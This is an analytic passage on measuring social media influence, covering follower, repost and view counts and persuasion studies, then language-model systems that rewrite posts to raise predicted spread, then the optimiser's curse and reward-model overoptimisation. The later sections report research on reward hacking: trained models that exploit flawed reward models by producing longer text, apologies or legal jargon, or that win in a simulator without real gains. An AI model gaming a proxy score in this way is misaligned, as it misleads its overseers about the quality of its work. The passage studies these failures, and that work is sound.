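| Counts compared | All users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
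|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and retweets | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Across all users, the numbers of followers, retweets and mentions appear fairly well correlated, but Cha and colleagues attribute this to the many users with few followers and no retweets or mentions, who tie for last place on every list. Among the most followed 1% of users, the number of followers is a very poor predictor of the number of retweets. Only two people, Ashton Kutcher and Puff Daddy, were in the top 20 on all three lists. The most retweeted accounts included services that collect links, such as Mashable, while the most mentioned were mostly celebrities.

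Looking only at the top 1% itself weakens the correlation somewhat, because everyone in that group has many followers. Height matters less among professional basketball players for the same reason. But Cha and colleagues got similar results when they chose the top users by mentions instead, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Their result is also consistent with follower counts being useful for predicting retweets across Twitter as a whole, where accounts differ far more in size.

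Follower and retweet counts can't both be good measures of the same thing. Cha and colleagues treat an active audience as a better sign of influence than a large one, but they didn't observe whether anyone changed their mind, so we can't conclude from their data that retweets are the better measure.

### Sharing without reading

People often share links without opening them, so a repost doesn't necessarily show that even one person read the linked page and found it worth passing on. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of cases, people forwarded the link without clicking on it. They did this more often with politically extreme content and with content that matched their own politics.

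The data came from Meta, Facebook's owner, which had added random noise to protect users' privacy. The noise matters less for large counts, so the researchers used only links with more than 2,395 shares, according to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*. Eugene Cho Snyder, the study's second author, also notes that some people may have read the material in another way before sharing it.

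According to NJIT's article, only one in four users read the news they share, but the 75% behind that claim is the proportion of shares that were unread, not the proportion of people who share without reading. Suppose one person forwards nine links unread, and three others each read and forward one. Nine of the twelve shares, or 75%, are unread, even though three of the four people read what they shared.

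Journalists often misreport an older figure in the same way. Researchers who studied news links on Twitter estimated that 59% never got a click. StatsChat's *Read me first?* (2018) quotes a museum institute that took this to mean most people don't read an article before they share it. The figure doesn't show this, because a link may get no clicks if hardly anybody saw it, and the person who posted it may have read the article on the newspaper's own site. ClickZ's *Just because they're sharing it doesn't mean they're reading* gives the totals as 2.8 million shares and 9.6 million clicks, so the average share brought more than three clicks even though most links got none.

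The Twitter study provides evidence that clicks tend to come later than shares. infoDOCKET's *New Study Highlights Power of Crowd to Transmit News on Twitter* (2016) reports that people shared more than 90% of the links within a few hours, but 70% of the clicks came after the first hour and 18% in the second week. A count of early reposts can therefore miss much of the later reading.

A share without a click can still have influence, because the reposter's followers see the headline, and a headline can change minds by itself. Most views also go to posts with no outside link to click. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), posts with links to other sites accounted for 1.1% of views in American Facebook feeds in the second quarter of 2026. The other 98.9% went to posts like the librarian's, where most of the content is in the post itself.

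### Most liked and most seen

In 2021 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose posted a daily list of the ten Facebook link posts with the most engagement. Nieman Lab shows that four of the ten on 13 July were by the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. Facebook objected that the posts with the most engagement are not the ones that the most people see.

The company published its own list the following month. Stepanov (2021) wrote in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* that many of the most viewed Pages were about pets, cooking and family. According to Engadget, the usual leaders by engagement, including Shapiro, Fox News and Newsmax, did not appear in the report. The most viewed link, with 87.2 million views, led to a site that charges people to spend time with former Green Bay Packers football players (IDDP, *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing*).

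The difference between the two lists is some evidence that engagement and reach are different things, but the lists also covered different posts. Roose's list included only link posts by American Pages over 24 hours, while Facebook's report covered the whole feed over three months. Fewer than 13% of the views in that report were of posts with links, so the lists would have differed a lot even if engagement had matched reach perfectly. A fair comparison would rank the same posts by engagement and by reach.

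Facebook also had a reason to choose a flattering measure. It had reportedly prepared a report for the previous quarter and held it back because of what was at the top, according to the Integrity Institute.

Reach has more than one definition. Facebook counted how many people saw a site's links at least once. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) instead counted every appearance of a link, using data from a panel of paid volunteers. This moved The Daily Wire, Shapiro's site, up 135 places to 9th, and The Western Journal, another conservative site, up 196 places to 13th. Articles from Newsmax appeared in one New Mexico woman's feed 1,065 times in three months, but Facebook's method would count her only once.

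Whether it is better to count people or views depends on what repetition does. If the first article changes the woman's mind and the other 1,064 add nothing, counting people is right. If each article adds a little, counting people misses nearly all of the effect. The formula for influence works with either count, as long as researchers measure the effect in the same unit, per person or per view.

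The contrast of 2021 has since faded. In the second quarter of 2026, conservative commentator David J. Harris Jr. had the Page with the most viewers in the United States, 139.4 million. Fox News was second and Newsmax 14th. The lists can't show whether engagement has become a better guide to reach or Facebook's feed has become more political.

### Views multiplied by persuasion

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated both parts of the formula for Facebook links about COVID-19 vaccines. Their method, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes it, had three steps:

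1. Show people headlines from 130 stories about the vaccines in randomised experiments, and measure how each changes their intention to get vaccinated.
2. Use these results, along with ratings from other people and a language-processing model, to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links from the first three months of 2021.
3. Multiply each link's predicted effect by the number of users who viewed it, according to Facebook's data.

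*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports experiments with 18,725 participants in total. Headlines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated mainly when they suggested the vaccine was harmful to health, whether or not the headlines were true.

Facebook links about COVID vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine. But the flagged links got only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, while the unflagged ones got hundreds of millions. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the unflagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per American Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for the flagged links, a 46-fold difference.

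A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views come to 0.037 views per user. In the experiments, each view of a false claim lowered intentions by about 1.5 points. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives an average drop of 0.056 points, close to the published 0.05.

One *Chicago Tribune* headline, about a healthy doctor whose death two weeks after vaccination was under investigation, got 54.9 million views. That is more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

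These results partly support using spread as a measure. Differences in view counts explained nearly all of the difference in total impact between flagged and unflagged links, so view counts alone would have been enough to identify the more harmful group. This works because all the links compared pushed readers in the same direction. An article that reassured 54.9 million people about the vaccine would have had the same reach and the opposite effect, and a forecast of spread doesn't include the direction of the effect.

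The estimates also rely on experiments that measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. People probably pay more attention to a headline in a survey than in a feed, so the experiments may overstate the effects. If they inflated the effects of both kinds of link by a similar factor, this would change the totals more than the 46-fold ratio. The researchers multiplied the effects by views, which Facebook had to supply, and did not test whether using likes or reposts would have led to the same conclusion.

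### A feed without reposts

Removing reposts from people's feeds is a more direct way to find out what reposts do. In *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this on Facebook for three months around the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned some consenting users to feeds without reposts and compared them with users who kept their normal feeds.

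People who were shown no reposts saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, by 0.07 standard deviations according to Cunningham (2023), which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. But the political attitudes of people in this group did not change significantly. The effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than the other one, was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations.

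So reposts change what people see and, slightly, what they know, but there is much less evidence that they change people's political opinions. Andrew Guess, quoted in Princeton SPIA (2023), draws a similar conclusion about reposts and about ranked feeds, which he tested in a separate experiment.

Some reposts could still change attitudes without affecting the experiment's result. The experiment removed every repost at once, and these presumably included posts for and against both parties, whose effects could cancel out. The effect of a single persuasive post also wouldn't be visible in an average over everything people saw in three months.

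Cunningham argues that small effects in this experiment and two similar ones are compatible with social media having large effects on society. He says the experiments reduced users' exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15%, and the surveys came after about six weeks on average. Participants' friends and relatives also kept their usual feeds. He guesses that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure.

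With an estimate just under 0.03 and a margin of error of 0.03, the true effect could be nearly 0.06, and multiplying that by 20 gives about 1.2 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of that rise, because it began about 20 years before social media existed and many other countries have not had a similar rise. His multiplier is a rough guess, but the calculation shows that a null result for individuals does not rule out a large overall effect.

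### Reacting to what one dislikes

Three people reposted the librarian's post. Two of them liked it and one shared it to mock libraries, but each repost adds one to the count.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between what people react to and what they want to see. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

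The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations:

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Own anger after reading | +0.27 |
| Own happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Opinion of their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
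| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking picked, so predicted engagement was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the newest tweets to the ranked ones. Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own tests, in which people nevertheless spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

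The ranked tweets did make readers think worse of their political opponents, so engagement and influence can rise together, at least for immediate feelings. But an author trying to win over the other side would not want this effect, and Milli and colleagues warn that it may not last. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than American Twitter users in general, and X has since replaced the ranking software.

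Asking people what they want is an imperfect alternative to measuring engagement. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by stated preference, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same.

A post can also have influence without much engagement. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok, the chatbot built into X. People often asked Grok to settle political arguments. Its replies got 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies in the same conversation. Readers may have ignored Grok, or they may have accepted its answer and stopped arguing. Either would reduce replies, and the study did not measure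 whether anyone's beliefs changed.

### Engagement for sale

Engagement is also easy to fake. If a campaign buys 500 reposts from automated accounts that nobody follows, the post's cascade grows by 500 accounts, but its reach along the follower network doesn't grow. An estimator trained on such cascades will predict that the campaign's posts spread well.

Some counts are even easier to inflate because users control them directly. Cha and colleagues tried ranking Twitter users by how many tweets they had written, which put robots first, and by how many accounts they followed, which put spammers first. Reposts are harder to fake because they have to come from other accounts, but faking them is still possible.

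Fake reactions can increase a post's reach if a ranked feed counts them as genuine interest. For most readers, this extra exposure is probably a bigger danger than being persuaded because the likes make an opinion look popular. Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023) reports that seeing a lot of likes on a post did not make people more likely to agree with it, except among the heaviest users of social media.

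Investigators of influence campaigns therefore look for signs that real people outside the campaign have taken up its message. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020, has six levels. A campaign is at the first level if it stays within one community on one platform. A campaign reaches the fourth level when mainstream news media repeat its claims, the fifth when celebrities do, and the sixth when it calls for violence or provokes a policy response. This kind of uptake is harder to buy than reposts, but news coverage is still mainly a sign of reach, because readers may not believe it.

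### When a repost count is enough

Researchers and advertisers use engagement because the counts are free, arrive within minutes and exist for billions of posts. Measuring persuasion is too slow and expensive for an author to do for every draft. A simple experiment with two groups needs about 3,200 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07 standard deviations, and about 17,400 in each to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.03.

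Reposts also cause exposure, as the experiment by Guess and colleagues confirms. A repost forecast is therefore useful to an author who mainly wants more people to see a message, although a forecast of views would be better. A business that sells attention, such as a publisher paid by the number of people who see an advertisement, is selling reach, and it is the advertiser who needs to care whether readers change their minds.

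The advertiser needs to know more. Peng and colleagues treat spread and what follows from it as two separate forecasts, and their Taobao data include almost 3 million purchases that came after people had passed a promotion on. Other purposes also call for a measure closer to the goal:

| Purpose | Is a repost forecast enough? | A better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Selling exposure | Often | Views by real people |
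| Choosing which posts moderators check first | Partly | Expected views times likely harm per view |
| Selling a product | No | Purchases by people who saw the post, compared with a random group who didn't |
| Filling a public hearing | No | Extra people who attend |
| Changing opinions | No | A randomised experiment with a survey |

Moderators need to know how much harm a post could do as well as how far it will spread. Allen suggests that platforms should pay more attention to posts from the accounts with the most followers, instead of looking only for the most blatant falsehoods. A repost forecast could help find such posts early, but it would rank a popular recipe above a moderately popular health scare unless somebody also estimated the harm.

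### Getting data on actual views

Estimating influence with the formula requires data on views, which used to be very hard to get. CrowdTangle, the Facebook-owned tool Roose used for his lists, showed likes, comments and shares but not how many people had seen a post. Researchers can now get data on views from several sources, but each is incomplete.

Platforms publish some viewing figures. X shows view counts on posts, which made the studies by Galeazzi and colleagues and Pfeffer and colleagues possible. Meta's quarterly report lists the 20 posts, Pages, links and domains with the most viewers in the United States. But the top 20 posts account for only about 0.03% of all views, so the report contains almost no data on ordinary posts. Meta also counts a view whenever a post appears in someone's feed, even if the person scrolls past it.

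Researchers usually have to apply for more detailed data. Sundar and colleagues got theirs through Social Science One, a research consortium that worked with Meta. The Meta Content Library, which opened in 2023, gives approved researchers view counts for many public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Since October 2025, European Union rules have let vetted researchers request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to society.

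Researchers can also collect data directly from users, as The Markup did with its panel and Milli and colleagues did with their browser extension. The data show what appeared in participants' feeds without relying on the platform's own figures. But the participants are volunteers, and a panel of a few hundred or a few thousand people will contain few or no views of a post as small as the librarian's.

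The librarian could more easily ask people at the hearing how they heard about it. Some who mention the post would have come anyway, so the answers will tend to overstate its effect, but they are still better evidence than the three reposts.

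## Systems that rewrite posts to spread further

Nearly all programs that rewrite posts to spread further use the same loop. A language model writes new versions of a text, an estimator scores them, and the program either keeps the best version or trains the model to write more texts like it.

Suppose the estimator gives the librarian's post about the hearing a score of 4.0, and three rewrites scores of 3.5, 4.6 and 5.1. The simplest program publishes the third rewrite. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes a system of this kind for email notifications from Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. A program that uses reinforcement learning instead adjusts the language model to make texts like the third rewrite more likely and texts like the first less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write high-scoring text at the first attempt.

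The score goes up either way because the program selects for it. Finding out whether more people would share the text requires someone or something outside the loop.

### Prompts and simulated spread

Zhao and colleagues prompted three small language models, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Mistral, to revise Weibo posts so that people would share them more, without training the models for the task. They used their estimator to compare different prompts. They left out a fourth model, LLaMA 2, because it often refused the task.

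In the simulation, the original posts spread to 121.92 accounts on average. The table shows how much further the rewritten posts spread, averaged over the three models:

| Added to the basic prompt | Gain in simulated spread |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1% |
| Two popular and two unpopular posts, the same ones each time | 16.1% |
| Popular and unpopular posts similar to the one being revised | 14.3% |
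| Three posts that the author's audience had reposted | 16.3% |
| Three posts that an influential member of the audience had reposted | 14.1% |
| A summary of the audience's interests | 14.8% |
| Three posts drawn at random from the whole dataset | 17.5% |

Zhao and colleagues report the first two averages as 10.7% and 16.8%, but averaging their results for the individual models gives the figures above.

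The paper concludes that information about the audience helps, because every prompt that included it did better than the basic prompt. But including random posts instead helped slightly more. The audience's own posts did better than random ones only with Phi-2, and by less than one percentage point. The benefit probably came from giving the model real posts to imitate. Every post in the dataset had at least five reposts, so even the random ones were examples of posts that had spread.

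The predicted gains were largest for authors with the most followers. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a tool could widen the gap between popular and unpopular authors.

The researchers measured all these gains with the estimator alone. They acknowledge that nobody had posted the rewritten texts, so there were no real reposts to compare with its predictions.

### A reward for keeping the meaning

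The system by Qian and colleagues learns from its scores. A small network chooses GPT-4's edits by adjusting six settings between −100% and 100%. These control emotion, practical value, storytelling, links to everyday life, how easy the format is to share, and how good the text makes the sharer look.

If a revision raises the influence score, the reward is

r = √(ΔL × C)

where ΔL is the gain in the score and C is the similarity between the embeddings of the new and original texts. A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction.

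Suppose one rewrite of the library post raises the score by 0.09 and has a similarity of 0.96. Its reward is √0.0864, or 0.29. A second rewrite raises the score by 0.16 but has a similarity of only 0.50, so its reward is 0.28. The first rewrite gets the higher reward, although the second has the larger predicted gain. When a rewrite lowers the score, the reward is −√(−ΔL × (1 − C)), so the penalty is greater if the meaning has also changed.

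The similarity term made little difference. Removing it raised the average predicted gain from 20.7% to 22.0% and lowered the average similarity only from 0.951 to 0.947. GPT-4 may stay close to the original even without the term, or the similarity measure may miss important changes. For example, a rewrite that moves a hearing from Tuesday to Thursday would probably still have a similarity close to 1.

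Most of the predicted gain didn't require training. Just asking GPT-4 to rewrite the messages raised their scores by 14.0%, while trying random dial settings and keeping the best result raised them by 17.9%.

All these percentages are probably too high, because they come from the 40 lowest-scoring messages in a sample of 200. Some messages score low because they are dull, and others because the estimator underrates them. The estimator may not make the same error on a rewritten version of an underrated message, so the score will tend to rise even if the new text is no better. This affects every method in the comparison, so the ranking of the methods may still be right.

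Qian and colleagues also tested rewritten tweets on people, which Zhao and colleagues did not. They paid 100 participants who used X and had recently engaged with the topic, showed each of them 100 pairs of tweets, and asked which version they would be more likely to share. Participants picked the rewritten version 64% of the time.

The survey measured *stated preference*, which can differ from what people do. Respondents had to choose one of the two tweets even if they would never share either. Suppose 64 of 100 people prefer the rewrite, but the only three who would ever share the post all prefer the original. The rewrite would win the survey even though none of the 100 would repost it.

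Participants also compared the rewritten tweets only with the originals, not with GPT-4's plain rewrites. They may therefore have preferred the rewritten tweets for GPT-4's polish rather than for anything the training added.

### A simulated network that reacts to tone

Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train the language model itself, Gemma-2B. The model completes phrases such as "Cats are the most" or "Brexit is the most", and the training adjusts it according to how a simulated network reacts to the text.

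Each simulated user has an opinion between 0 and 1. A classifier rates the text from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and this rating is the only thing about the text that affects its spread. Users engage with the text if its rating is within 0.2 of their opinion, and everyone who engages passes it on to their followers. Suppose five followers of the librarian have opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The first three would engage with a text rated 0.2, and the last two would engage with one rated 0.85.

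The reward is the square root of the product of the number of engaged users and a readability score. The score is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs and rises with longer words and sentences. Coppolillo and colleagues treat a higher grade as a sign of better writing. Raising the grade from 4 to 16 doubles the reward, as does engaging four times as many users.

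In most of the artificial networks tested, the model learned to engage nearly as many users as possible. When opinions were mostly negative, its usually cheerful text gradually became negative. It also did much better than GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in networks where opinions were not mostly positive. But those models completed the same phrases without any information about the network, so the comparison shows that training on a simulator's feedback helps a model do well in that simulator.

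The researchers also used real follower networks from Twitter discussions of the Brexit referendum and Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum. In the Brexit network, a user's opinion was 0 for Remain and 1 for Leave, but the rating for a text still measured only how positive the text sounded. In the simulation, an upbeat tweet about staying in the European Union would therefore appeal to Leave supporters.

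To compare the model's texts with real tweets, they ran both through the simulator from the same starting accounts:

| Side | Users engaged by a real tweet | Users engaged by a generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2,700 | 2,799 |
| Remain | 3,739 | 2,422 |
| Italy, No | 2,233 | 2,233 |
| Italy, Yes | 435 | 412 |

Coppolillo and colleagues call the results highly comparable, but the generated Remain text engaged 35% fewer users than the real tweet. All the engagement figures are simulated, including those for the real tweets.

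The paper compares the simulator's predictions with actual retweets for the most engaging tweets in the Brexit data. These tweets had a few hundred retweets each, while the simulator predicted about 1,000 to 3,500 engaged users. The two counts rose together, but on the fitted line, 1,000 more simulated users correspond to only about 40 more retweets. The fitting method also disregards points far from the line, so the simulator may predict retweets less accurately than the reported R-squared of 0.86 suggests.

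### A test with 35,000 advertisers

AdLlama, which Jiang and colleagues built at Meta, is the only one of the four systems that its developers tested on people using a real feed. It suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The advertiser can run up to five versions of the same advertisement.

The researchers first trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of older advertisements. The advertisements in each pair had the same image, title and targeting, and differed only in their main text. The reward model gives each text a score. The sigmoid function, which Zhao and colleagues also use, then converts the difference between two scores into the estimated probability that the first text had the higher click rate. For example, a difference of 0.3 gives a probability of 57%.

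Training on pairs of texts helps for the same reason that Tan and colleagues' matched tweets do. A model trained on single texts may predict click rates fairly well just by distinguishing restaurants from estate agents, while a model trained on pairs has to learn what made one restaurant text better than the other. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods, and the model trained on single texts was worse at ranking similar texts.

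Even with pairs, the reward model picked the better text only about 57% of the time. Some pairs were probably too close for anyone to call reliably. But a reward model only slightly better than chance can still be useful for training, as long as its errors don't all favour the same kind of bad text.

They then trained the language model to maximise

reward score − β × drift − α × length

*Drift* measures how far the model's word choices have moved from those of the original model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long texts without it. They don't explain this tendency, but longer texts also did better in all three comparisons of wording by other researchers. The reward model may have learned to favour length, and the language model could then keep making its texts longer. Even with both penalties,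 the text became repetitive or irrelevant if training went on for too long, so they used a version from earlier in training.

The experiment ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and included 34,849 American advertisers. The researchers randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate examples of good rewriting. Click rates were about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The 95% confidence interval for that increase, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be very small or twice the estimate.

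This is good evidence that giving advertisers AdLlama increased clicks. It is weaker evidence about the texts themselves because, as far as the study reports, Meta did not divide showings evenly or randomly among an advertiser's versions. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best. Upworthy's randomised tests avoid this problem, so *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses them as a benchmark for causal effects.

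The difference matters because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions, an average of 19.9 each instead of 16.8. If every text is equally likely to have a click rate of 2%, 3% or 4%, a single text averages 3%, but the better of two texts averages 3.4%. AdLlama could have raised the click rate partly by giving the delivery system more texts to choose from, even if its texts were no better on average.

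Uneven delivery may also have affected the training pairs. Both texts in a pair had the same targeting, but the system could still have shown them to different people. If it showed one text mainly to people who click a lot, that text would have the higher click rate whatever its wording.

The experiment had no group without an AI tool, so it doesn't show how AdLlama's texts compare with what advertisers would have written themselves. It also doesn't show an increase in reach, since the number of times ads were shown did not change significantly. Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, not purchases, although they describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment.

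### Letting readers pick the headline

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent field test, in which the Chinese technology company Baidu compared rewritten headlines with the originals on a feed with about 100 million daily users. A language model writes several headlines for each item. A selector shows each one a number of times, then shifts towards the ones that get the most clicks. If one headline gets 50 clicks from its first 1,000 showings and another gets 30, the first will get most of the later showings.

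These are the changes in click rate compared with the original headlines:

| System | Change in click rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate headlines with high click rates | −1.50% |
| The same model, plus selection by live clicks | +1.37% |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning, plus selection by live clicks | +2.28% |
| The same, with a headline chosen for each reader | +2.57% |

Without selection, the rewritten headlines did worse than the originals, even though the model had learned from successful headlines. Selection improved results by nearly three percentage points, reinforcement learning by 0.9 and personal choice by 0.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from measuring readers' reactions rather than predicting them. Chen and colleagues don't give margins of error, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance.

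The reward for the reinforcement learning combined predicted clicks with variety, novelty and faithfulness to the article. In an offline test, the training raised the average predicted click score by 24%, from 9.16 to 11.38. In the live feed, switching to the new model raised the click rate by about 0.9%. These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a 24% higher score doesn't mean 24% more predicted clicks, and because the selector had removed many of the weaker headlines from both versions before most readers could see them.

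The full system increased the time readers spent by 0.87%, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the headlines were not clickbait. If this figure refers to total time, the time spent rose less than the click rate did, so readers probably spent slightly less time on each item they opened.

### Predicted and real gains

The results look very different depending on who or what judged them:

| System | Judge | Measure | Result | Compared with |
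|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Their own estimator | Simulated cascade size | +10% to +17% | Original posts |
| Qian and colleagues | Their own estimator | Average predicted probability | +21% | Low-scoring original posts |
| Qian and colleagues | 100 paid participants | Preferred version | 64% chose the rewrite | Original posts |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | Their own simulator | Simulated engaged users | −35% to +4% | Four real tweets |
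| Jiang and colleagues | Facebook users | Clicks per showing | +6.7% | An earlier AI model |
| Chen and colleagues | Users of a live feed | Clicks per showing | −1.5% to +2.6% | Original headlines |

Estimators may well exaggerate the benefits of rewriting severalfold. Jung and An cite a study in which simulated readers overstated the effect of rewriting headlines. But the table can't establish that estimators do this, because cascade size and clicks per showing respond differently to the same improvement.

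A higher repost probability applies in every round of a cascade, so its effect compounds. At a reproduction number of 0.8, for example, raising every repost probability by 3.4% raises the expected cascade size from 5 to about 5.8, a gain of 16%. A simulated 16% gain in spread could therefore come from a smaller improvement per reader than the 6.7% that Jiang and colleagues measured for clicks.

A direct test would randomly publish either the original or the rewritten version of each post, count the reposts, and compare the actual gain with the predicted one. None of these studies ran such a test. If posts average three reposts each, the librarian would need at least 550 originals and 550 rewrites to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% gain.

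A better estimator might at least make the predicted gains more believable. Jung and An suggest using a model trained on real audience behaviour as the reward for a system that writes text, but they have not tested this.

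## How estimator errors distort the text that gets written

Suppose the librarian asks a language model for 20 rewrites of the post about the hearing and publishes the one with the highest predicted spread. Each rewrite has a true effect on the number of reposts, measured on a logarithmic scale, so 0 means no change and 0.1 means about 10% more. The true effects and the estimator's errors are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the effects and 0.2 for the errors.

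On average, the winner's predicted gain is about 0.42, or 52% more reposts. Its true gain is about 0.08, or 9%.

### The optimiser's curse

The estimator in this example is unbiased. Its errors cancel out over all 20 rewrites, but the rewrite with the highest estimate usually has a large positive error.

Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true effects and *s* that of the errors. Each estimate is a true effect plus an independent error, so the estimates have a variance of t² + s². Their covariance with the true effects is t². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the slope of the line that best predicts the true effect from the estimate:

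expected true effect = estimate × t²/(t² + s²)

Here the factor is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.224, and the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's estimate is therefore about 1.87 × 0.224 = 0.42, and multiplying that by the factor of 0.2 gives about 0.08.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, and they recommended shrinking the estimates before acting on them.

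Choosing the top-scoring rewrite is still better than choosing at random, which would give no gain on average. Searching through more rewrites also helps a little. With 200, the predicted gain rises to 85% and the true gain to 13%. Errors of this kind make the forecast much too optimistic, but they don't make the text worse.

Shrinking all 20 estimates by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, but shrinking the less reliable ones more can. Suppose a plain rewrite has an estimate of 0.3 with a typical error of 0.1, and a strange one has an estimate of 0.5 with a typical error of 0.3. The factors are 0.5 and 0.1, so the plain rewrite has the higher expected true effect, 0.15 compared with 0.05.

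### When more search makes the text worse

An estimator is trained on posts people have written and is usually most accurate on similar posts. A program that searches for high-scoring text may find text unlike any in the training data, and the estimator's errors are largest on such text.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a program can write three texts:

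| Text | How often the program writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score combines true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in C. It would do well in an ordinary test, because more than nine in ten comparisons between different texts are between A and B, which it ranks correctly. But if the program makes several attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, it will choose C whenever C turns up:

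| Attempts | Chance of choosing C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 200 | 98% | 0.41 |

This is *overoptimisation*. A little search improves the text, but too much leaves it worse than no search at all.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure overoptimization carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large model's scores in place of human judgements, which would have cost too much. They trained smaller models to predict which answers the large model preferred, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, either with reinforcement learning or by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the search went on, the scores the large model gave these answers rose at first and then fell.

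For picking the best of many answers, they found that

true gain = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the drift from the original model. Drift here is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the probabilities of different texts have moved. The constants α and β depend on the smaller model that guides the search. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger models and more training data gave better results.

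Independent noise, as in the 20 rewrites, can't explain the fall, because it only slows the true gain. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a model may keep giving them higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

Other researchers have found similar failures:

- The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.
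- *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words during training. On 320 test questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 the other way round.
- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimisation even in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't cure it.

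Not every flawed score makes true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every text still ranks the texts perfectly. With other errors, true quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the search favours texts that the estimator overrates.

### Rare but enormous errors

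Search is especially risky when the errors have a heavy tail, because the highest score then probably comes from an enormous error rather than an unusually good text.

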